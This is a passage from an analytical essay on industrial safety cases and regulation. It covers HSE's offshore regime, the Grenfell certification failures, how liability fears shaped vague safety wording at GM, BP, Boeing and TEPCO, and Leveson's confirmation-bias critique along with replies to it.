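Steinzor's second objection is that Britain tolerates too much risk. She says the rules allow safety cases to be no more protective than a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, which makes the figure sound like a target. HSE's guidance, which she quotes in a footnote, describes 1 in 1,000 a year as the maximum tolerable risk to an individual. Below that limit, an operator must still reduce the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. A platform with a risk of 1 in 2,000 would therefore fail if a cheap change could halve that risk. Steinzor similarly treats HSE's £1 million value for a life as a cap on spending, although she reports that the figure used in practice is generally six times higher.

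She has a point about the limit, which is high. If all 200 workers on a platform faced a risk of death of exactly 1 in 1,000 each year, one would die every five years on average. The limit is also the most exact part of the test, and most installations can probably meet it, as 12 of HSE's 13 did after the planned improvements. Whether a case deserves acceptance will therefore usually depend on the vague part of the test, what is "reasonably practicable".

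Steinzor also doubted that the United States could staff such a system. It had 55 to 60 inspectors for about 3,500 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, or roughly 60 facilities each. She cites a consultant's estimate that the safety case for a medium-sized North Sea platform is between 390 and 610 pages long. At 500 pages per facility, each inspector would have had about 30,000 pages to assess. Smaller facilities would presumably need shorter cases, but an inspector with close to that workload would have little time to ask what an operator meant by "acceptable". These figures don't cover staffing at HSE, but they show how easily a country could adopt safety cases without enough people to challenge them.

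### Why the regulator has to be good

Defenders of safety cases agree that safety cases don't work without a strong regulator. Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining "Safety Case"*, lists a competent, independent and well-resourced regulator among five things the system needs, and warns that acceptance can otherwise become a rubber stamp. Inspectors must be able to talk to a company's risk managers as equals, which means paying inspectors far more than regulators usually do. They also have to visit the site and check that the controls described in the case are working. Hopkins cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson on the importance of independent challenge, although she is a critic of safety cases.

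Hopkins calls the duty to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) "inherently vague", but thinks the vagueness helps the regulator. In 2009 the American workplace-safety agency proposed to fine BP $87 million for failing to reduce risks at its Texas City refinery, where an explosion had killed 15 people in 2005. One dispute was over whether existing relief valves had to meet an industry standard. BP argued that the standard was only a recommended practice, and that existing valves at most American refineries didn't meet it either. Hopkins argues that such technicalities wouldn't help BP under a general ALARP duty, because the question would be whether it had done everything reasonably practicable. Courts can turn to good industry practice for guidance on that question.

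A vague duty can be hard on an operator because it leaves no loopholes in the rules. A vague claim makes things easier for the operator, who has written a loophole into it. A regulator with enough expertise can use the duty to insist on a better claim, for instance by refusing to accept that risk is ALARP until the operator says how fast its valves must close.

Paterson published his defence in the same journal issue as Steinzor's critique, and disagreed with her about Key Programme 3. The inspections found that structures were in reasonable condition, but that pipes and valves were deteriorating and managers didn't fully understand the risk of running with degraded safety equipment. Paterson blames how the industry and HSE had applied safety cases, and concludes that safety cases leave the regulator's role "in no way diminished". He thinks the regulator should concentrate on risks that operators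 miss, which is more manageable than writing detailed rules for the whole industry. Britain had tried detailed rules after an Act of 1971. Officials took about eight years to produce the full set, and the rules on controlling wells came last, in 1980, when some of the largest North Sea fields were already producing.

Hopkins and Paterson make a good case that a demanding regulator would stop many vague claims. Key Programme 3 gives mixed evidence on whether HSE was demanding enough. HSE's inspectors found the unmeasurable standards, but on installations that were operating under safety cases HSE had accepted.

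### The Grenfell certificates

Evidence from the construction industry shows an applicant and an approver settling on convenient wording together, which the offshore evidence does not. In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), a volume of its Phase 2 report, examines how manufacturers sold cladding and insulation for tall buildings. The manufacturers relied on certificates from bodies such as the British Board of Agrément (BBA) and Local Authority Building Control (LABC). Buyers took these as independent assurance, but the manufacturers were the certifiers' customers, and the Inquiry calls the certificates a "powerful marketing tool".

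The tower's cladding panels, made by Arconic, were the main reason the fire spread so fast. The BBA had certified them in January 2008. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 28* reports that the BBA agreed to say that the panels "may be regarded" as having a Class 0 surface, a fire rating that allowed their use on high-rise buildings. This wording leaves out whether the panels had passed a Class 0 test, who may regard them as Class 0, and why. Contractors and building control officers told the Inquiry that they had trusted products because the products had BBA certificates.

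Arconic knew more than the certificate suggested, so ignorance is a poor explanation for its part in the wording. France's national testing organization for construction had tested the panels in December 2004, and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the results made clear how the panels would react to fire. In July 2006 Arconic's British sales representative, Colin Southgate, warned senior colleagues that the company's fire certificate didn't apply to these panels. He admitted that Arconic had been giving customers certificates for other products to see if that would keep them happy.

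Kingspan made K15, an insulation board. The law firm Beale & Co, summarizing the Inquiry's findings, says the BBA and LABC both compromised their independence by discussing or negotiating the wording of their certificates with Kingspan, and agreed to include misleading language. In January 2014 a rival manufacturer, Celotex, asked LABC how K15 had got its certificate. According to Inside Housing's *Grenfell insulation firm intentionally dishonestly secured certificate*, LABC's technical sales director replied that because the board had a Class 0 description, "it can be termed a material of limited combustibility". But limited combustibility is a stricter requirement on the material itself, while a product can earn Class 0 based on how its surface behaves in a fire. LABC later certified Celotex's own board, RS5000.

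Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for 'systematic dishonesty' by inquiry report* recounts that the Inquiry found the strategies of Arconic and Kingspan dishonest, but said they succeeded largely because of the incompetence of the BBA, the certifier. The BBA had an "ingrained willingness" to accommodate customers, and accepted wrong and misleading wording from manufacturers. Lack of skill and a motive to mislead are usually rival explanations for bad wording, but here both contributed.

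The companies dispute parts of this. In a statement carried by The Independent, Arconic denied misleading any certification body, customer or member of the public. Kingspan accepts that parts of the early certificates were "capable of being misunderstood" and that someone should have told the issuing bodies, but denies that its shortcomings contributed to the fire. Builders had used little K15 on the tower. The record on Arconic is incomplete because three current or former employees refused to testify, citing a French law against disclosing commercial information for foreign proceedings. The Inquiry had their written statements and many internal documents, which police had obtained from Arconic's offices in France, and thought these were enough to reach clear conclusions.

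Unlike the BBA, HSE is a public regulator that can shut an installation down and doesn't have to compete for the operator's business. It can also examine the evidence behind a claim, whereas a builder reading a certificate usually sees only the wording. So an oil company would probably find it harder to get a misleading sentence past HSE than Kingspan did with the BBA. But HSE's inspectors discussed cases with applicants in private, often before putting anything in an Issue Note, and many of the notes ended with the operator rewording or explaining its argument. Those conversations could have made top-level claims either more precise or vaguer. To find out, someone would have to compare the first submissions with the versions HSE accepted, and both are confidential.

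## How does fear of liability shape the wording?

American law gives companies a reason to be vague about safety both in public and in private. After an accident, a plaintiff's lawyer may be able to sue over a public statement that proved false, and can use internal documents as evidence of what the company knew. But some courts have let people sue over vague assurances, and British safety law gives operators a reason to keep exact records.

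### Why a general assurance is safer in court

Investors who sue an American company for securities fraud generally have to show that it made a false or misleading statement and that the statement would have mattered to a reasonable investor. They also have to show that the company knew the statement was false, or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result.

Suppose an oil company's crews test only half of its shutdown valves each month. An untested valve sticks, a platform burns and the share price falls. If the company had told investors "we test every shutdown valve monthly", they could check that against the test logs, but they would have no log to check if it had said only "safety is our priority". A judge would probably treat that vaguer statement as puffery, meaning it is too general for a reasonable person to rely on.

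BP made both vague and specific statements before its Macondo well blew out in 2010 and sank the Deepwater Horizon rig. Mondaq's *Southern District of Texas Offers Guidance as to the Types of Representations* describes how a federal judge in Texas rejected investors' claims about BP's "commitment to safety" and the priority it gave to "process safety performance". But he let them sue over BP's statement that it and its contractors could recover about 491,721 barrels of oil a day from a spill in the Gulf of Mexico, almost twice BP's own highest estimate for a worst-case spill. The well released over four million barrels, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation* (2012). BP could have recovered that much in well under two weeks at the rate it had claimed.

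The judge had ruled only that investors could try to prove the recovery figure was fraudulent. BP settled, so they never had to. The Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse dates the final judgment to February 2017, almost seven years after investors first sued. Even an exact statement that a company could defend at trial may lead to years of litigation.

Judges usually decide whether a statement is puffery at the start of a case, when they assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and ask whether they would be enough to support a claim. In securities cases, plaintiffs normally can't demand internal documents until their case survives this stage. A vague statement can therefore keep investors from seeing the emails that would show whether the company believed it.

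The coal company Peabody benefited from the same distinction. Investors sued over its statements about its safety practices, a fire at one of its mines and its plans to reopen the mine. Shearman & Sterling's *Southern District Of New York Pares Claims In Putative Class Action Against* reports that the court allowed the claims about the fire, a specific event, to proceed. It dismissed the claims about the other statements because it considered them puffery, predictions or opinion.

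Vague claims are also harder to challenge under advertising law. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own and took on a factual meaning only in advertisements comparing the company's sauce and dough with a competitor's. By the same reasoning, "our cars are built for safety" would be harder to sue over than "our cars stop in 40 metres from 100 km/h".

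The puffery rule has a reasonable defence. Almost every company says it cares about safety, so investors learn very little from the statement, and if courts treated it as a guarantee, shareholders could sue after every accident. But the rule depends on readers being sceptical, and in the laboratory experiments on disclosure, people weren't sceptical enough. The people who rely on a safety claim may also have less experience of corporate language than investors do.

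### When the company only states a belief

A company can also protect itself by presenting its claim as an opinion. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in Omnicare v. Laborers District Council. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors in a share offering that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and investors argued that the statement had been false.

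The Court held that a sincere opinion doesn't become a false statement of fact because it proves wrong. If the coffee is cold, "the coffee is hot" is false, but "I think the coffee is hot" is still an accurate report of what the speaker thinks. A company can nevertheless be liable for an opinion in three situations, which are easy to illustrate with the sentence "we believe the system is acceptably safe":

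- The managers did not believe it.
- They attached a false fact to it, as in "we believe the system is acceptably safe because it passed all its tests", when it had failed two.
- They left out facts about the basis for their opinion, such as having run no tests at all, that made the statement misleading to a reasonable investor.

The Court limited the last of these. An opinion isn't misleading just because the company knew a fact that weighed against it, so one engineer's dissent might not make it misleading if better-informed colleagues had good grounds to disagree with that engineer. Omnicare concerned the law on share offerings, but lower courts have applied its reasoning to fraud claims too.

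Under the ruling, "We believe" is safer than a flat statement, but only if the company has looked into the matter about as thoroughly as readers would expect. A company with a decent basis for its belief still doesn't have to set a limit or say what would change its mind, so it can leave most of the five-part test unanswered.

This kind of wording helped protect the oil company Anadarko when investors sued over its statements about health and safety compliance, after methane from one of its wells caused a fatal explosion at a house in Colorado. According to Shearman & Sterling's *Southern District Of Texas Dismisses Securities*, the court found almost none of the statements misleading, partly because no reasonable investor would read them as a guarantee of full compliance. The court treated Anadarko's statement that it believed it was in compliance as an opinion that investors couldn't sue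 over.

### Vague assurances that people could sue over

Judges do let some lawsuits over general safety statements proceed. Boeing made such statements about the 737 MAX after the first of two crashes that together killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing, Ex-CEO Unable to Escape Fraud Claims Related to 737 MAX* (2024) reports that Judge Franklin Valderrama let shareholders pursue some claims against the company and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. He held that the shareholders had adequately alleged that Boeing knowingly made false statements about the plane's safety and about whether "existing procedures" were enough for crews to handle the problem with its stabilization. He has since let many of the shareholders sue as a group, according to ch-aviation's *US court grants investor class action over B737 MAX*.

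After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing said the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The claim sounds like advertising and doesn't specify a harm, a rate or a level of confidence. The US Securities and Exchange Commission still brought charges over it, alleging that Boeing knew by then that the plane's flight-control software posed a continuing safety problem. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying them.

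Other investors had less success with a separate lawsuit about Boeing's statements on the crashes and the plane's return to service. A&O Shearman's *Northern District of Illinois Narrows Securities Fraud Class Action Against Leading Commercial* (2026) reports that another judge in the same court dismissed most of their claims in March 2026. He had already dismissed claims over many of the statements because the investors hadn't adequately alleged that they were false. Neither companies nor investors can therefore be sure whether a general assurance will support a lawsuit.

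Context can also make a general claim specific enough to sue over. In 2012 a federal court in West Virginia let investors sue the coal company Massey Energy over its assurances about safety, after an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people. Massey had regularly stressed safety to investors and had published an injury rate to support its claims. BP's investors could also sue over its claims of progress on process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks. An independent panel had made recommendations to BP on its safety procedures, which gave the court something to check BP's general claims of improvement against. In its later opinion in *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas described the statements it had let investors sue over as measured against those recommendations.

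These cases suggest that vague wording protects a company less when the company knows more about the risks. If Boeing's engineers had found nothing wrong with the software, the same sentence would have been hard to attack. This gives a company a reason to avoid writing down, or even finding out, anything that contradicts its public claim.

All of these statements were public. Investors rarely see a safety case, so the puffery rule probably affects annual reports and press releases more than the top-level claims engineers write. Engineers have more to fear from discovery, in which each side in an American civil lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other.

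### General Motors' word list

An engineer's memo that describes a switch as dangerous can help a plaintiff show that there was a hazard and that the company knew. Evidence that the company knew can also lead to punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company and are added to the victim's compensation. General Motors trained its staff with this risk in mind.

In 2014 GM recalled about 2.2 million American cars because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position, which cut the power and sometimes kept the airbags from inflating. It then reached a settlement with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. Attached to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) are slides from a training session that GM held on 31 January 2008 for staff who worked on car interiors. The last part of the session was about how to write. GM gave its staff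 a list of substitutions, including these:

| Instead of | Write |
|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications |
| Defect | Does not perform to design |
| Good, bad | Above, below or exceeds specification |

GM also listed "judgment words" to avoid in reports and presentations. The list had 69 words and phrases, according to The Hill's *GM to staff*. Some were lurid, such as "deathtrap", "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus". Others were words engineers often need to describe a hazard, including "dangerous", "defect", "failure", "serious" and "safety related".

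GM was open about its reasons. It asked staff how they would react to seeing their words in a major newspaper or on television, and it showed them a slide with a memo that lawyers had used against DaimlerChrysler at trial. In it, a manager warned that a survey the regulator wanted could give "product liability credence to a hypothesis we have long ignored". The same slide had a Ford engineer's recommendation, written without emotional language, to repair certain vehicles with painted handles. The recommendation was presumably awkward because it showed that Ford had known about a repair, since a headline on the previous slide reads "Ford dismissed call to fix latch".

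GM wanted its engineers to be precise about some things. It told them to be accurate, to avoid ambiguity and to avoid "vague non descriptive words". It suggested measurements, such as a crack 25 millimetres long, or a flame that grew to 100 millimetres in 15 seconds and then went out. One of its sample comments described windshield wipers that ran for three or four seconds and then stopped for seven or eight minutes.

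An engineer who followed this advice could measure a crack to the millimetre, but couldn't write that the crack made the car dangerous. A safety case written this way would have exact evidence at the bottom and a vague claim at the top. British offshore operators wrote their safety cases in much the same way. Ignorance explains this pattern less well than it would explain a case that was vague throughout, because the writers have the facts and leave out the judgement.

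Leaving out the judgement also had legal significance. NHTSA's *Consent Order* explains that a manufacturer must notify the regulator and car owners once it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it is related to safety. It has five working days to tell the regulator. GM's list included both "defect" and "safety related", so it discouraged staff from writing down the conclusion that would have started the five-day period. The slides don't connect the list with this duty, and whoever wrote the list may have been thinking only of newspapers and juries.

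Some of the advice can be justified without reference to liability. GM had reviewed ten weeks of safety comments from people who drove company cars, and judged that 34% contained inappropriate language, such as subjective opinions. An engineer does learn less from "Scary for the customer" than from an account of what the wipers did. But GM also classed "This is a safety and security issue" as unhelpful, though a driver might reasonably think that this was the most important thing to report.

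GM admitted in the settlement that it had reported the ignition defect late, and agreed to pay $35 million, the maximum penalty for a related series of violations. It also agreed that its future training would "expressly disavow" statements like those in the writing guidelines. A GM spokesman quoted in Fox Business' *GM to engineers* said the company's culture had changed since 2008 and that it now encouraged staff to discuss safety issues.

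NHTSA's penalty against GM came to about $16 for each recalled car. GM later paid $900 million in the related criminal case and also faced lawsuits from victims and car owners. The fines NHTSA could impose were small compared with these sums, so a company worried about money would have had more reason to write for a future jury than for the regulator.

### The notes that nobody took

GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate why the recall had taken more than a decade. Staff told him that they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any. He found no lawyer who had given that instruction, no witness who could name such a lawyer, and no document that contained it (quoted in Jennings, 2016). The rule had become an "urban myth" that employees passed on to each other. As a result, many GM committees left no clear record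 of who attended, what they discussed or what they decided.

Fear of liability can evidently affect documents without anyone giving an order. An investigator might find no written instruction to keep a claim vague, even if everyone involved believed the lawyers wanted it vague. The GM employees were also wrong about normal practice, at least according to a legal-ethics expert quoted by Business Standard, who said corporate law offices don't usually ban note-taking.

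GM showed the same caution in describing a problem with its ignition switch. In February 2005 it sent dealers a notice that explained the cause and said the car could "stall", according to Valukas (2014) in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch*. GM later removed the word, as the headline of CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) indicates. Valukas found that staff considered "stall" a "hot" word because it might raise a safety concern and suggest that GM should recall the car. GM had already used the word, so neither ignorance nor lack of skill explains the deletion.

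But avoiding certain words explains only part of the delay. Valukas blamed it mainly on engineers who did not understand that the airbags wouldn't inflate when the switch had slipped, and on committees that kept passing the problem along. Not knowing about the airbags, the engineers treated stalling as a customer inconvenience. They had made that mistake by 2005, so the 2008 training can't have caused it. ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* relays the argument that the approved vocabulary hid meaning and discouraged critical thinking. That vocabulary could have made the mistake harder to correct, since "condition" is easier to ignore than "safety defect".

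Some critics think Valukas was too kind to GM. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, told him that his report was a corporate defence against criminal charges and left out material showing that senior managers considered stalling on a safety defect. Jennings also notes that Valukas's law firm had an existing relationship with GM. If the critics are right, GM's behaviour was due less to ignorance and perhaps more to fear of liability.

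### Fukushima and the fear of new rules

A safety rule can also be used as evidence against an operator. This seems to have worried TEPCO, which ran Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where three reactors melted down after a tsunami in 2011. The parliamentary inquiry's report, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), concluded that, from TEPCO's perspective, new regulations would have interfered with the running of its plants and "weakened their stance in potential lawsuits". The commission considered this enough motivation for TEPCO to oppose new safety rules aggressively and draw out its negotiations with regulators. The quotation is from the English summary, but the official text is in Japanese.

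The commission doesn't explain how a new rule would have weakened TEPCO's position, but it mentions lawsuits by anti-nuclear activists. If the regulator had required plants to withstand a higher tsunami, activists could have argued that any plant without the new protection was unsafe and always had been. Without such a rule, TEPCO could say that it met every requirement.

TEPCO and its regulators had long made a definite claim, that "the safety of nuclear power is guaranteed", which a single serious accident would refute. The commission thought this gave them a shared interest in avoiding lawsuits and shutdowns. Fear of liability helped to preserve this overconfident claim by discouraging rules that might have tested it. The regulator told operators that they didn't need to consider a complete loss of power, then asked them to write the justification. TEPCO's central list of risks did not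 include a severe accident.

Besides TEPCO's concern about lawsuits, the commission describes cost-cutting and a fear that reactors would have to shut down, but it doesn't estimate how much each mattered. Its finding is still unusually direct, since official inquiries don't often name fear of litigation as a reason for resisting safety measures.

### When the operator has to prove it did enough

A company may need precise records to defend itself, which is a reason to avoid vague claims. British law makes this argument fairly strong. The Health and Safety at Work Act requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and section 40 reverses the usual burden of proof in prosecutions for breaking that duty. Once prosecutors have shown that an employer exposed people to a risk, the employer must prove on the balance of probabilities that doing more was not reasonably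 practicable. This standard is less demanding than the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt".

The Court of Appeal upheld this arrangement in R v Davies in 2002, partly because the employer is the one who knows what it did and why. In R v Chargot in 2008, the House of Lords held that prosecutors don't have to identify exactly what the employer should have done differently. A vague safety case is therefore little help to a defendant. "We considered the risk acceptable" doesn't show a court which precautions the company considered or why it rejected them.

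Suppose a platform has 100 workers, each with a 1 in 5,000 risk of death a year. A new £2 million valve system would cut that risk to 1 in 6,000. Over 20 years it would prevent about 0.07 deaths on average, a benefit of £0.4 million if the operator values preventing a death at £6 million. The system would cost five times its benefit. No fixed ratio determines whether that cost is grossly disproportionate, but an operator that did this calculation before an accident could present it in its defence. An operator that wrote only "the risk is as low as reasonably practicable" would have to reconstruct its reasoning afterwards, when a court would have more reason to doubt it.

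The same calculation might be dangerous in front of an American jury, because the plaintiff's lawyer could say that the company had put a price on its workers' lives. In a study of mock jurors published in 2000, the economist Kip Viscusi found that a cost-benefit analysis didn't protect companies from punitive damages, and that jurors tended to award more against companies that had done one. An operator in both countries would have good reason to write the analysis in Britain and some reason to avoid it in the United States.

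Even in the United States, though, having no record of safety work can add to a company's legal risk. In the summer of 2013 GM received an evaluation warning that it could face punitive damages over the ignition switch. According to Valukas's account, quoted by Jennings, this was because plaintiffs had a "compelling" argument that GM had essentially done nothing about the problem for nine years. Cautious wording had not hidden the defect either. An investigator working for the family of a woman who died in a Chevrolet Cobalt found it by taking two switches apart and comparing them, which GM had not managed to do in years of its own investigations.

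The reverse burden of proof encourages operators to keep detailed evidence, but not necessarily to make a precise top-level claim. "The risk is as low as reasonably practicable" matches almost word for word what an employer has to prove in court, so a cautious lawyer might well prefer it to a number. If the operator promised a risk below 1 in 10,000 and investigators later estimated 1 in 4,000, prosecutors could quote the promise.

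An operator might try to get both kinds of protection by keeping exact analysis in its files and putting a vague claim at the top of its safety case. This could work if the analysis supports the claim. If it doesn't, prosecutors or plaintiffs who obtain the files can use the operator's own figures to show that it knew the claim was misleading.

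## Are safety cases written to justify decisions already taken?

Some engineers write safety cases to justify decisions that managers have already taken. Both critics and defenders of the method admit this, though nobody seems to have counted how often it happens. Something similar happened at NASA, which relied on formal reviews before each flight instead of safety cases. Before each of the two Space Shuttle accidents, people who had grown used to a fault called it acceptable, and most of them probably believed it.

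Suppose a railway has spent £200 million on a train-control system and announced that the line will open in May. In February, a test shows that trains sometimes take 430 metres to stop in heavy rain. If the top-level claim is that trains will always stop within 400 metres, the claim is false, and the railway has to change the system, the speed limit or the claim. If the claim is "the system is acceptably safe to operate in its context", the person writing the safety case can point out that such heavy rain is rare, that drivers can brake early and that the signals leave some distance to spare. All of this may be true, so the writer can reach the conclusion the railway needs without lying, and perhaps without noticing any pressure to reach it.

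A late start can also make the claim easier to defend in law, because whether risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) depends partly on what an improvement would cost. Suppose better brakes would prevent harm worth £2 million. At the design stage they would have cost £500,000, and the railway would have had to fit them. Now that the trains exist, the brakes would cost £20 million, ten times their benefit. Whoever writes the safety case can therefore honestly argue that risk is ALARP without them, even though the trains still need 430 metres to stop.

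### The apologetic safety case

Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, described this problem in a 2008 article, "Are Safety Cases Working?", which the Military Aviation Authority summarizes in its manual. A thorough safety case that starts after the design is final may show that the system isn't safe enough. Redesigning the system is often too expensive or politically unacceptable, and restricting how crews use it means it does less of what the owner bought it for. The safety case's writers can instead assemble whatever evidence they have into an argument of the form "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...". Kelly called the result an "apologetic safety case".

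The reason given for not fixing X is sometimes a good one. One way to check is to ask whether the engineers would have accepted it at the start of the project, when fixing X was still cheap. If they would have fixed X then, the argument depends on how late the safety case was written as well as on how safe the system is.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and her colleague Thomas made a similar point in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023). They warned that checking a system only after engineers have built it creates strong incentives to find minor patches that someone can argue are "safe enough", instead of better solutions that may need more rework.

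Kelly listed six other traps. One, the "approximation to the truth", directly concerns vague claims. An author writes that all identified hazards "have been acceptably mitigated" and refers the reader to the hazard log, where the position is less straightforward. A reader who trusts the summary may never open the log. In a "prescriptive" safety case, authors work through a standard clause by clause or reuse an old structure, until every case in an industry looks much the same. In the "illusion of pictures", elaborate coloured diagrams make both authors and readers overconfident.

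The remaining three traps concern how people use the safety case. They may treat it as a document to produce, or shelve it once the regulator has accepted it. An industry may also learn to write safety cases but neglect the skills needed to challenge them. Most of the traps can occur without a prior decision to justify. Prescriptive cases result from copying, and weak reviews from a lack of skill. The apologetic case is the one in which somebody clearly benefits from a loose conclusion.

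Kelly supported safety cases and wanted authors to start them early enough to influence the design. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject the idea that they are only ever written at the end of development. RobotCorp's draft, written before the company had put its new controls in place, is one exception, but a claim about "only ever" is easy to refute. In *Measurement + Control*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, another defender of safety cases regrets that people so often apply goal-based standards retrospectively, and concedes that the usual reply, that this isn't a proper use of safety cases, is becoming weaker.

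### Leveson's argument

Leveson objects to safety cases even when their authors start on time. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe, and she thinks asking for such an argument is a mistake. Her case against it, including points she added in emails in 2014, runs roughly as follows:

1. People who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to ignore evidence that it isn't.
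2. Under goal-setting regulation, the company also chooses what evidence to show the regulator.
3. A regulator who reads an argument for safety tends to adopt its authors' point of view instead of acting as their adversary.
4. Review therefore can't be relied on to correct the authors' bias.
5. Rules that require specific analyses are safer, because the company has to do them whatever it believes.

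Few engineers dispute that people who write safety cases set out to argue that the system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) accepts that confirmation bias is a real weakness of current practice, and adds that writing the case late makes it worse by increasing the pressure to "show the system is safe". *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) says that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a case free of the bias. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (White, 2014), by an engineer who has written several safety cases, accepts that authors start out intending to argue for safety but questions whether this counts as bias, since few people would begin a safety case if they expected to conclude that the system was dangerous.

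The third premise is more contentious, and Leveson's main example only partly supports it. In the mailing-list thread *NYTimes*, Leveson (2014) describes a new air traffic control standard that agencies and experts on both sides of the Atlantic had written and a very long list of people had vetted. She found the supporting analysis "dangerously incomplete". Her team easily found important cases it had missed, and its authors had invented some of the probabilities, especially for human behaviour. This shows that many reviewers can miss serious gaps. But Leveson also blames the methods, which were based on the assumption that accidents happen only when components fail. Reviewers trained in those methods might have missed the same gaps even if they had no wish to approve the standard.

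Andrew Rae, another safety researcher, offered evidence relevant to both premises in a post that *Safety Cases* (White, 2014) quotes. He thought that looking for evidence that something is true works against looking for evidence that it is false. He asked other engineers how often they had seen someone analyse a finished or nearly finished design, discover that it wasn't safe enough and get it corrected. In the quantitative risk analyses he had seen, this had happened only when somebody reviewed the analysis, not while the analysts were doing it. One person's experience is weak evidence, but it suggests that Leveson is right about authors and too pessimistic about reviewers.

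Les Chambers, who had written a safety case for an underground railway in Asia, objected to the fifth premise. He argued that a developer can select its facts under any kind of regulation, and that the paperwork from a compulsory test may be little guide to how good the test was. Leveson replied that a prescribed process isn't subject to confirmation bias, because the developer only has to follow it. This seems too strong. A rule can require a hazard analysis, but an engineer still has to decide which hazards belong in it and how likely each one is. Leveson was appalled by the analysis behind the air traffic standard, which used fault trees and event trees, two long-established techniques.

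She preferred an approach like that of MIL-STD-882, an American military standard that requires developers to carry out particular tasks, including hazard analysis, though she didn't claim this approach was perfect. She thought it unwise to let companies choose how to meet a goal before engineers had methods for checking whether the companies had met it.

After Leveson's paper appeared, many government employees, company lawyers and engineers called her. She concluded that some American companies, mostly in industries without a good safety record, saw the safety case as a way around strict procedural standards. They expected to write whatever they wanted in it, save money on hazard analysis and use any design they liked. Her account is second-hand and she names no company, but it is testimony that some people valued the freedom a safety case gives its author.

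### Can a strict regulator correct the bias?

Peter Wilkinson worked for the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) from 1991 to 2001 and helped develop its safety-case regime, so he had a stake in the argument. In *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review written in 2011 and revised in 2014, he accepted that Leveson's points about confirmation bias were important and said they were why Britain and Australia put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by a regulator. He thought regulators there had higher status and salaries than those in the United States, at least in the past, and that Leveson had given them too little attention.

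Wilkinson also disputed Leveson's claim that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". He found no source for it and said that published data, for example from the North Sea, did not support it. He was right to ask for a source, but his own data couldn't settle the question either. The HSE series he cited began in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime did, so it can't be used to compare accident rates before and after the change. Major accidents are also rare, and counts of minor injuries are a poor guide to them.

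Wilkinson also complained that Leveson relied too heavily on one notorious failure, the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, and quoted too little from a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. That review found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. For some companies, writing the case was the first time they had examined their operations so systematically. But Vectra reviewed *perceived* benefits, and a company that has just spent over £1 million on a safety case may be inclined to believe that it helped.

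The first round of offshore cases is a fair test of Wilkinson's reply, because nearly all of them came too late to influence the original design. HSE's inspectors raised objections and operators planned improvements, although HSE refused none of the cases, which might suggest that both sides had treated the outcome as settled. The decision to keep a platform running may have been fixed in practice, but its equipment could still be changed, so a regulator could correct some of the decision's effects without overturning it.

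Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, raised a different objection. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), he thought Leveson was using the wrong term. In his strict sense, confirmation bias means that you believe something, act as if it were true, experience the world as if it were true and end up believing it more firmly for that reason alone. Leveson was instead describing an assessor who faces hundreds of pages, doesn't understand half of them and reads at the end that "this system is acceptably safe in operation". Ladkin agreed that such an assessor might accept the conclusion because honest people had obviously worked hard on it, and that this was a bias worth naming.

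Ladkin's main point is that assessors in civil aviation also read long technical arguments from companies that want approval, whether or not anyone calls the documents a safety case. He knew of companies that presented the same case for the same equipment both in proceedings that use the term and in ones that don't. He saw no reason why the label should change an assessor's psychology. If he is right, the problem Leveson found arises whenever a company is asked to vouch for its own product, and abolishing safety cases wouldn't fix it.

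Tom Ferrell, an aviation consultant, thought the way evidence is reviewed in American civil aviation kept the bias fairly mild. The regulator lets designated engineers, many of whom work for manufacturers, check much of the evidence on its behalf. According to Ferrell (2014), in *NYTimes*, several of these engineers and government specialists check one another's work, and at least one of them is supposed to be free from the project's cost and schedule pressures. He warned that the system breaks down when such pressures influence the review, or when reviewers check the format of the data instead of its content, and he expected safety cases to have the same weakness.

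Boeing's 737 MAX was certified under this system a few years later. After two of the planes crashed, an international panel of aviation authorities reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did certification work for the regulator. This supports Ladkin, because something like the bias Leveson feared appeared in a regime without formal safety cases.

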